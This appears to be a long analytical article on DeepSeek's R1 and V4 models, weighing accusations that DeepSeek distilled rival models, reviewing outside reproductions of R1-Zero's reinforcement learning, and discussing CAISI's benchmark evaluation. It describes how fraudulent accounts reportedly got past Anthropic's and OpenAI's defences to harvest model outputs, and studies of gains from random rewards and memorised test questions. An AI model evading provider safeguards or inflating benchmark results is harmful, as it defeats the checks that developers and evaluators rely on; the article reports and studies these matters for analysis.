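At the start of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME was 15.6%. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. With an accuracy of 0.1%, it would have solved only 1.6%. Anything that raised the base model's initial accuracy, including any answers from OpenAI's models in its pre-training data, therefore made the reinforcement learning more productive.

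### DeepSeek's denial

In the revised paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says "we did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, when developers often use their best data. It also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

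These denials concern only OpenAI, not Anthropic or Google, and cover only pre-training and reasoning examples. DeepSeek also trained R1 on non-reasoning examples from the set it had used to fine-tune V3, and the denials do not settle whether any of those came from a rival's model.

The admission about web pages is more credible than the denials, because it weakens DeepSeek's claim to have done everything itself. But it also partly serves the company's interest, since the web pages could innocently explain any traces of OpenAI's models that outsiders find in DeepSeek's.

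### The accusations

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). On 12 February 2026 it made a firmer accusation in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was continuing to "free-ride" on American laboratories and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that DeepSeek employees had allegedly reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

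The Taipei Times (2026), using a Bloomberg report, describes the memo as a warning about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor. Evidence about a later model reveals little about R1, but people soon confused the two. In testimony to the same House committee, Yusuf Mahmood said flatly that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He also cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. Nearly every developer uses external data, so this is hardly an admission of distillation.

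Anthropic published more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

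Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, to specific researchers there. Some of the requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training examples for a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning.

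The shared payments and coordinated timing are weaker evidence than the traced accounts. Anthropic describes resellers that run thousands of accounts and mix different customers' requests, and a reseller's software might produce the same patterns. The kinds of request are stronger evidence, since someone who only wanted help with programming would have little reason to ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. But Anthropic published only an approximation of one prompt and no logs. It also did not say when DeepSeek made its requests or which DeepSeek model they helped to train.

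Anthropic cited only its own terms of service and regional restrictions when it accused the laboratories, but press accounts overstated the legal basis of the charge. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic had accused the laboratories of violating corporate law.

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI directly accused DeepSeek of using distilled data to train R1 and V3. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for this purpose between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so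 the agencies may have had later versions in mind. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the list are clearly old enough to have been used for the original R1.

The entries for Moonshot have similar problems. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so this data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits almost any use.

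The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The figure does omit this, but buying the data would not have cost much. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for Anthropic's mid-sized models, a billion tokens of output costs $15,000. The agencies' objection makes more sense if they mean the cost of the research behind the American models, which DeepSeek could exploit without paying for it.

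The agencies' advice to American companies could also make closed models harder to test. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation, such as use without idle periods. The agencies suggest that providers send suspected distillers to weaker models, or alter the answers they receive, without telling them. A researcher running a long automated benchmark may look much like a distiller, and could then unknowingly publish a score for a weaker model than the one she meant to test.

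On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) gives grounds for the order other than distillation, mainly the risk that sensitive data would reach servers in China, so the order is not evidence that officials had confirmed the distillation.

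### The replies

DeepSeek had not responded publicly to OpenAI's accusations when Anthropic made its own, Liu reported, although it had answered the *Nature* referees five months earlier. CNN asked the company for comment again in September, according to *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's commerce ministry responded that the agencies' claims were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the state-run Global Times. Even if distillation is neutral and widely used, DeepSeek could still have done everything the agencies alleged.

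ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also accused American companies of having "extensively distilled Chinese models". Some probably have, but DeepSeek's MIT licence permits it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called Anthropic "guilty" over the data on which it had trained its own models. Musk's charge has no bearing on what DeepSeek did, though it may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves.

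### Weighing interested testimony

Anthropic and OpenAI could see who sent requests to their models, the requests themselves and the models' answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. DeepSeek knows whether it trained on them, but has an obvious reason to deny it. Outsiders can see neither the two companies' logs nor DeepSeek's training data.

The accusers had interests too. Their rivals' low prices threatened their business, and a cheap model looks less impressive if it depends on an expensive one. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Nobody else can inspect its logs, so it was unlikely to be caught if it exaggerated.

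Two details in Anthropic's account nevertheless make it unlikely that the company invented it. Anthropic admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defences, which is embarrassing for a firm that sells security. It also attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to the much less famous MiniMax, whereas a company inventing figures to alarm Congress would probably have attributed the most to DeepSeek.

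Testimony from an interested party can still be good evidence. As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose a reader starts with even odds that DeepSeek's staff collected Claude's answers in bulk. She thinks Anthropic would publish such a detailed accusation with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises her belief from 50% to 86%.

DeepSeek's denial about R1 is much weaker evidence. An innocent company would almost certainly deny the charge, and a guilty one might deny it with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for guilt is then about 0.9, so the denial lowers a 50% belief in guilt only to about 47%.

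The agencies' advisory is harder to assess. CNN thought it added evidence for the accusations, while Chen and Li wrote that it provided none. Its section on DeepSeek names models and skills but gives no account records or samples of the data. If the agencies relied mainly on what OpenAI and Anthropic had told them, their agreement adds little independent evidence. They may have had their own intelligence, but the date errors suggest that nobody checked the list very carefully.

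People at DeepSeek probably collected answers from American models at some point, but the evidence that such answers went into the original R1 is much weaker.

### Whether distillation explains R1's performance

Even if DeepSeek used a rival's outputs for R1, those outputs may not be the reason the model performed so well. Examples written by a stronger model could have been very valuable, since fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples brought Dev1 to 59.0% on AIME. But R1-Zero reached 77.9% without any fine-tuning examples, according to DeepSeek, and other groups that retrained models with DeepSeek's method also saw improvements in reasoning.

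If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million tokens, about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That is far too little to build a base model, but plenty to fine-tune one. DeepSeek says that it used V3 to choose between answers when it trained R1's reward model for helpfulness, and that it used no such reward model for reasoning tasks. If Claude did grade answers for DeepSeek, it may have been for a later model.

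A rival's outputs could more easily have improved R1's general answers, where the later stages of training made the most difference and DeepSeek's denials are weakest. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled fit this explanation, since they include legal tasks, creative writing and answering questions, but not mathematics, for which R1 became famous.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo that distillation could produce models that only appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International. Outsiders can test this by running the weights on new problems, regardless of where the training data came from.

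The influence of OpenAI's answers on the web is the hardest to rule out, because they could have made V3's base model better at guessing correct answers before reinforcement learning began. They cannot easily explain why V3 was better than its competitors, since any developer that collected web pages in 2024 would have collected similar answers. Researchers could measure their effect by applying DeepSeek's method to a base model trained only on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

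## Repeating the training described in the DeepSeek-R1 report

DeepSeek's most important scientific claim about R1 was that a base model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate. Outsiders could not check DeepSeek's account of its training data, but they could test this claim by training their own models. Within weeks, several groups had used similar training to raise mathematics scores, mostly with models about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's. Other researchers then found that part of the improvement reflected abilities the models already had, understated starting scores or luck.

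### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model behind the claim, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model first wrote 16 answers to each question. The prompt required the reasoning to go between one pair of tags and the final answer between another, but did not specify how to reason. The answers differed because the model picked each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability.

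A program then rewarded correct final answers and correct use of the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in a long training run may find answers that the network wrongly scores highly.

Next, the algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question. In a group of G answers, answer i has the reward rᵢ and the advantage

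Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. An older algorithm, PPO, normally trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO saves that computation by using the group's average.

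Finally, the algorithm changed the weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek used them for 16 successive updates, so the model had already changed by the time of the later ones. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm raises the average of

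min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as probable as before, the algorithm stops pushing it up. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a recent version of itself.

R1-Zero finished at 77.9% on AIME 2024, or 86.7% when DeepSeek counted only the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

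### What other groups had to supply

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and the smaller distilled models, but not everything others would need to repeat the training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce the work and lists what DeepSeek withheld: the questions used for reinforcement learning, many of the settings, and the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune the smaller models, about 600,000 of which were reasoning examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1-Zero's training data as coming from unknown sources. DeepSeek did not release its training code either. The *Nature* version of the report gave more settings, but it appeared after most of these attempts had finished.

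Few groups could have afforded to repeat this training on V3's base model, since training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours. Most used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which were free, much smaller and already good at mathematics.

### The reproductions

TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, appeared within days of R1. It trained small Qwen2.5 models on number puzzles, such as making 68 from 3, 5 and 21. Its developers reported that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to check its attempts and try again, in a run that cost less than $30. A model with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed.

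The SimpleRL group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used 8,000 competition problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pre-trained heavily on mathematics. The group reported that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 43.3% with the same base model after 27 hours on eight A100 chips. Those 216 GPU-hours would cost $432 at $2 per GPU-hour.

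DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a larger experiment, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on the same base model. The team reached only 30% with plain GRPO, but 50% after several changes, such as raising the upper limit on ρ and discarding questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. DeepSeek's January report had evidently omitted details that made a large difference. The team published its code and data, so other groups did not have to rediscover those details.

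Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out to rebuild all of DeepSeek's procedure in public. For its best-known result, on distillation, the project collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. A program checked most of the solutions, and another language model judged 12% of the samples. Zhang and colleagues report that training on a subset of 94,000 problems gave better results than training on the full set, perhaps because the rest included easier problems.

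Other groups used even fewer examples. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The Light-R1 project fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 76,000 of R1's solutions and then on a few thousand harder ones, and the resulting model scored 73.0%. LIMO used 817 carefully chosen solutions from people and several models, and scored 57.1%.

These projects confirmed that reinforcement learning with checked answers can improve mathematics scores in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and that smaller models can learn to reason from R1's solutions. The distillation projects cannot show how R1 learned to reason, because they used solutions it produced after it was trained. None of the projects described here trained a model as large as V3 or had access to DeepSeek's data.

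### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek said that R1-Zero's tendency to stop and reconsider emerged during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this by running V3's base model, which had not had that training, on 500 mathematics questions. Its answers already included phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero corrected itself more often on the same questions, but its answers with self-corrections were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the tendency rather than created it.

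Counting words such as "wait" is a crude measure of self-correction, since a model can write them without correcting anything. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the count with a language model's judgement. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a follow-up to SimpleRL, used GPT-4o to look for responses that backtracked, checked intermediate results, divided the problem into smaller steps, or listed cases.

Liu and colleagues also found that the prompt's format could make a base model look much worse than it was. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when they gave it only the question, 26.5% with Alibaba's own prompt template, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Anyone who started training with DeepSeek's template would have seen a large improvement, but much of it would have been the model recovering abilities it already showed without the template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's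 pre-training text included questions followed directly by their answers, which trained the model to answer a question given without a template.

V3's base model, by contrast, rarely answered a question given without a template, and DeepSeek's template made it more likely to answer. R1-Zero's low starting score of 15.6% is therefore harder to attribute to the template.

Other base models gained much less from the training. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but improved it much more after further pre-training on mathematical text.

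### Two biases in the formula

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the growth could also come from the original version of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In the four-answer example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore does less to discourage long wrong answers than short ones.

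Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. If one of 16 answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and if eight are correct, it is 0.5. Dividing by it therefore boosts the harder question's weight about twice as much as the medium one's. Very easy questions get the same boost as very hard ones.

Liu and colleagues left out the two divisions to remove both biases. They called the result Dr. GRPO and tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but wrong answers were much shorter. Answers still became longer while the model was improving, so the bias explains only part of the growth in length.

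This weakens what had looked like independent confirmation of DeepSeek's account. Answers had grown longer in TinyZero, SimpleRL and a third project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. But Liu and colleagues found the division by length in the code of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and in three popular training libraries. The same flaw could partly explain the longer answers in at least two of the three projects.

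Without seeing DeepSeek's code, outsiders cannot tell whether the length bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* divides by the standard deviation but not by the length of the answer. However, the code may have followed the 2024 version instead.

### Rewards without information

If a model learns from knowing which answers are correct, it should learn nothing from random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

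| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The pattern did not hold for other families of models. Llama and OLMo models generally stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, while correct rewards still helped OLMo. The pattern was also weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other kinds changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

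Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write code. In 65% of its answers, it wrote a Python program and then generated the output itself, because it could not run the program. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

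They attribute the effect of random rewards to the limits on ρ. When rewards are random, upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average. But if a token's probability has risen above the upper limit, the algorithm ignores upward pushes and still applies downward ones. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. For a token with a probability of 0.85 and the usual ε of 0.2, the lower limit is 0.68 and the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The imbalance can therefore only push this token up. In this way, training makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

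Experiments supported this explanation. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer reliably raised scores, which rose or fell by chance from one run to the next.

The mechanism probably had less effect on R1. DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the lower limit was negative and had no effect, and the upper limit was 11 times the original probability. If DeepSeek applied the limits to single tokens, as many other groups do, few tokens would have reached the upper one.

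### The disputed starting score

The gains in *Spurious Rewards* also depend on the starting score of 49.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with those in Alibaba's releases and in standardised tests. Most of the papers had considerably understated the starting scores. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the original model when tested properly.

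Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% on MATH-500 for the same Qwen model without a template. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, 1.8 points above that figure, and 78.5% after training with correct rewards, 9.5 points above it. The two groups ran the model differently, so these differences are approximate, but they suggest that random rewards mostly trained the model to handle the prompt.

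Shao and colleagues had acknowledged that the model was very sensitive to prompts, but maintained that their findings held across different prompts. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that an irrelevant prompt could raise the MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Alibaba's default prompt. This supports both the critics' point about the starting score and the paper's main warning that a gain on a Qwen model may have little to do with the training method.

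The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* puts more emphasis on the limits on ρ and says that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. It recommends that researchers test several model families and include a run with random rewards as a control.

### Memorised test questions

Qwen's results could also be explained more simply if the model had been trained on the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without being given the rest. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any questions. This is strong evidence that many of the MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's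 training data.

Wu and colleagues then made a test that Qwen could not have memorised. A program generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as long combinations of fractions, squares and cubes. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial credit. If the correct answer is b and the model gives a, the reward is approximately

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

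For example, an answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75. The researchers trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others.

With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts it made before training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The results support DeepSeek's central claim better than most reproductions do, because the model improved on problems it could not have seen before and only when the rewards were informative.

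Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination. Their evidence that Qwen had seen the questions is stronger than their evidence for this conclusion, because their arithmetic problems also differ from competition problems in other ways. In a competition problem, the model has to choose a method, and switching to code can help. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But when they retold a question as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised types of problem and ways of solving them as well as particular answers.

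Later work has not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that do not appear in the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. It concludes that random rewards mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumption is risky, because a model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change.

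Test questions could also get into the reproductions' training data. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the fine-tuning projects they reviewed, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described proper checks for overlap between training data and the usual tests. Light-R1's developers reported finding some MATH-500 questions in several public datasets, including Open-R1's.

### Seeds and small tests

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model's answers depend partly on its random seed, the number that controls how its tokens are randomly sampled. If a model had a 25% chance of solving each problem, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. With the same chance per problem, the standard deviation on the 500 problems of MATH-500 would be 1.9 points.

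In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Switching computer clusters changed one model's score by up to 8 points, even when they averaged over several seeds. Another model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with a second.

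They then retested many published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME test and three for MATH-500. Some of their average scores, before and after reinforcement learning, were:

| Trained model | Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 76.9 | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 |
| Oat-Zero (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
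| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
| Open-RS3 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 84.9 → 84.2 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |

Liu and colleagues had reported a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, from a single run in which their model solved 13 of the 30 problems. In the retest it solved an average of 8.4. It still beat the base model, but by much less than in the original figures.

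Most of the gains that disappeared were in models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in *A Sober Look*, Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models they trace to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter version, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Reinforcement learning on base models, which is closer to what DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, did produce statistically significant gains.

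Some of the significant gains still did not carry over to new problems. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning that the developers' choices suited the older test. Contamination may have contributed, since Wu and colleagues found that, given only the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions and none from 2025. Running more seeds solves neither problem, because it only makes the average on the same 30 questions more precise.

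Outsiders have reproduced the fine-tuning on R1's solutions more closely. Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 35.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 52.3% and 39.0% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The differences are within the variation between seeds, so an outside group using its own data came close to matching DeepSeek's result on these tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also counted how often a model solved a problem at least once in several attempts. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised DeepScaleR's success rate by 9.0 points with one attempt but only 0.2 points with ten. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. s1.1, which learned from R1's solutions, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. On AIME 2025, however, DeepScaleR gained 2.2 points with ten attempts, and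 with 30 problems such small differences mean little.

### Larger models and automated reproduction

Most of the critical experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to a model with 671 billion. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. They suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pre-training, which the rewards can bring out. If so, random rewards might have an even larger effect on a model of V3's size. The main result in the 2026 version of their paper still comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

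DeepSeek or another large laboratory could test this fairly cheaply. *Spurious Rewards* used 300 training steps, about 3% of R1-Zero's 10,400. At R1-Zero's average rate, 300 steps on V3's base model would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, or $5,800 at $2 an hour. The laboratory would also need several hundred connected chips and software that can train such a large model.

AI agents may make reproduction easier by writing the missing code. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without using the papers' original code. OpenAI divided the work into 8,316 small tasks that a grader could check separately. The best agent in the main test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available credit. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this score is weak evidence of what they can do now.

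The two main obstacles to reproducing R1-Zero are the unpublished training questions and the cost of computation, and even perfect programming would not have removed them. AI agents could help more with small studies, for example by adding a random-reward control to dozens of published experiments or repeating each with ten seeds. A person would still have to check that the agent had not copied faults from the original code, as several groups seem to have done with the length bias.

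### What small experiments say about R1-Zero

Repeating the training successfully with a small model supports DeepSeek's description of the method. If R1-Zero's improvement had depended on something DeepSeek did not disclose, groups with different data and code would probably have failed. The most convincing successes are those in which correct rewards worked and random ones did not, such as the arithmetic experiment and the tests on OLMo. Almost any training seems to raise Qwen's score on MATH-500, so a gain there adds little support and has a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the odds calculation.

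Successful small-scale replications cannot confirm DeepSeek's own scores, its GPU-hours or its statement that R1-Zero had no worked solutions to learn from. They only partly test even the claim about learning without examples, because Qwen's pre-training text probably contained many worked solutions.

Failed replications are even weaker evidence about the original. Llama-3.2-3B was too weak to improve much until it was trained on more mathematics, and plain GRPO took Qwen2.5-32B only to 30% because the run lacked important details. Seen alone, those two results could wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had exaggerated. A failure would count heavily against DeepSeek only if another group had used V3's base model, DeepSeek's questions and a similar amount of computation.

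Partial replications are most useful for judging how much of a reported gain to believe. Changing prompts or seeds, or training with random rewards, moved Qwen's AIME 2024 scores by roughly 10 or 15 points. These effects are too small to account for most of R1-Zero's gain of 62 points, or almost 19 more problems out of 30. Contamination is harder to dismiss, because the AIME 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek finished training V3. Anyone with enough hardware can investigate this without retraining the model, by running R1-Zero's weights on problems published after its release.

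## Running the released models on independent benchmarks

Outsiders can also check the scores reported for a released model by running its weights on tests of their choosing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI checked one of DeepSeek's scores and got the same result, so the difference seems to come mainly from the choice of tests.

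### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4's weights on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode. It repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA-Diamond, and V4 scored 90%, which CAISI says reproduces DeepSeek's result. V4 would probably have scored lower than DeepSeek reported if CAISI had loaded the weights wrongly or cut the answers short.

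For the coding and security tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program, which lets the model use tools, see the results and continue, and set a token budget for each task. Using the same program makes the comparison more even, but a particular model might do better with a different one. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

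It chose nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
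| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4's score on the security puzzles is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

### One scale for all the tests

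To combine these results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI fitted them to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and gave the five fields equal weight. It then converted the abilities into points. A model with 200 more points than another has roughly three times the odds of solving a task, and a model with 400 more has ten times the odds.

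V4 scored 800 points, with a margin of error of 28. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6, at 999 points, would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5, at 1,260, about 93%. On a task 400 points harder, V4 would succeed about 9% of the time, Opus 4.6 24% and GPT-5.5 59%.

The formula assigns each model a single ability, so a model that does better than another on one kind of task should do better on every kind. The table does not quite fit this assumption. V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but was 199 points lower overall. The mathematics tests had little influence because nearly every model did well on them. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that scored 749 points overall, got at least 90% on all three. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so under equal weighting it could count for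 as much as the three mathematics tests together.

### The tests DeepSeek chose

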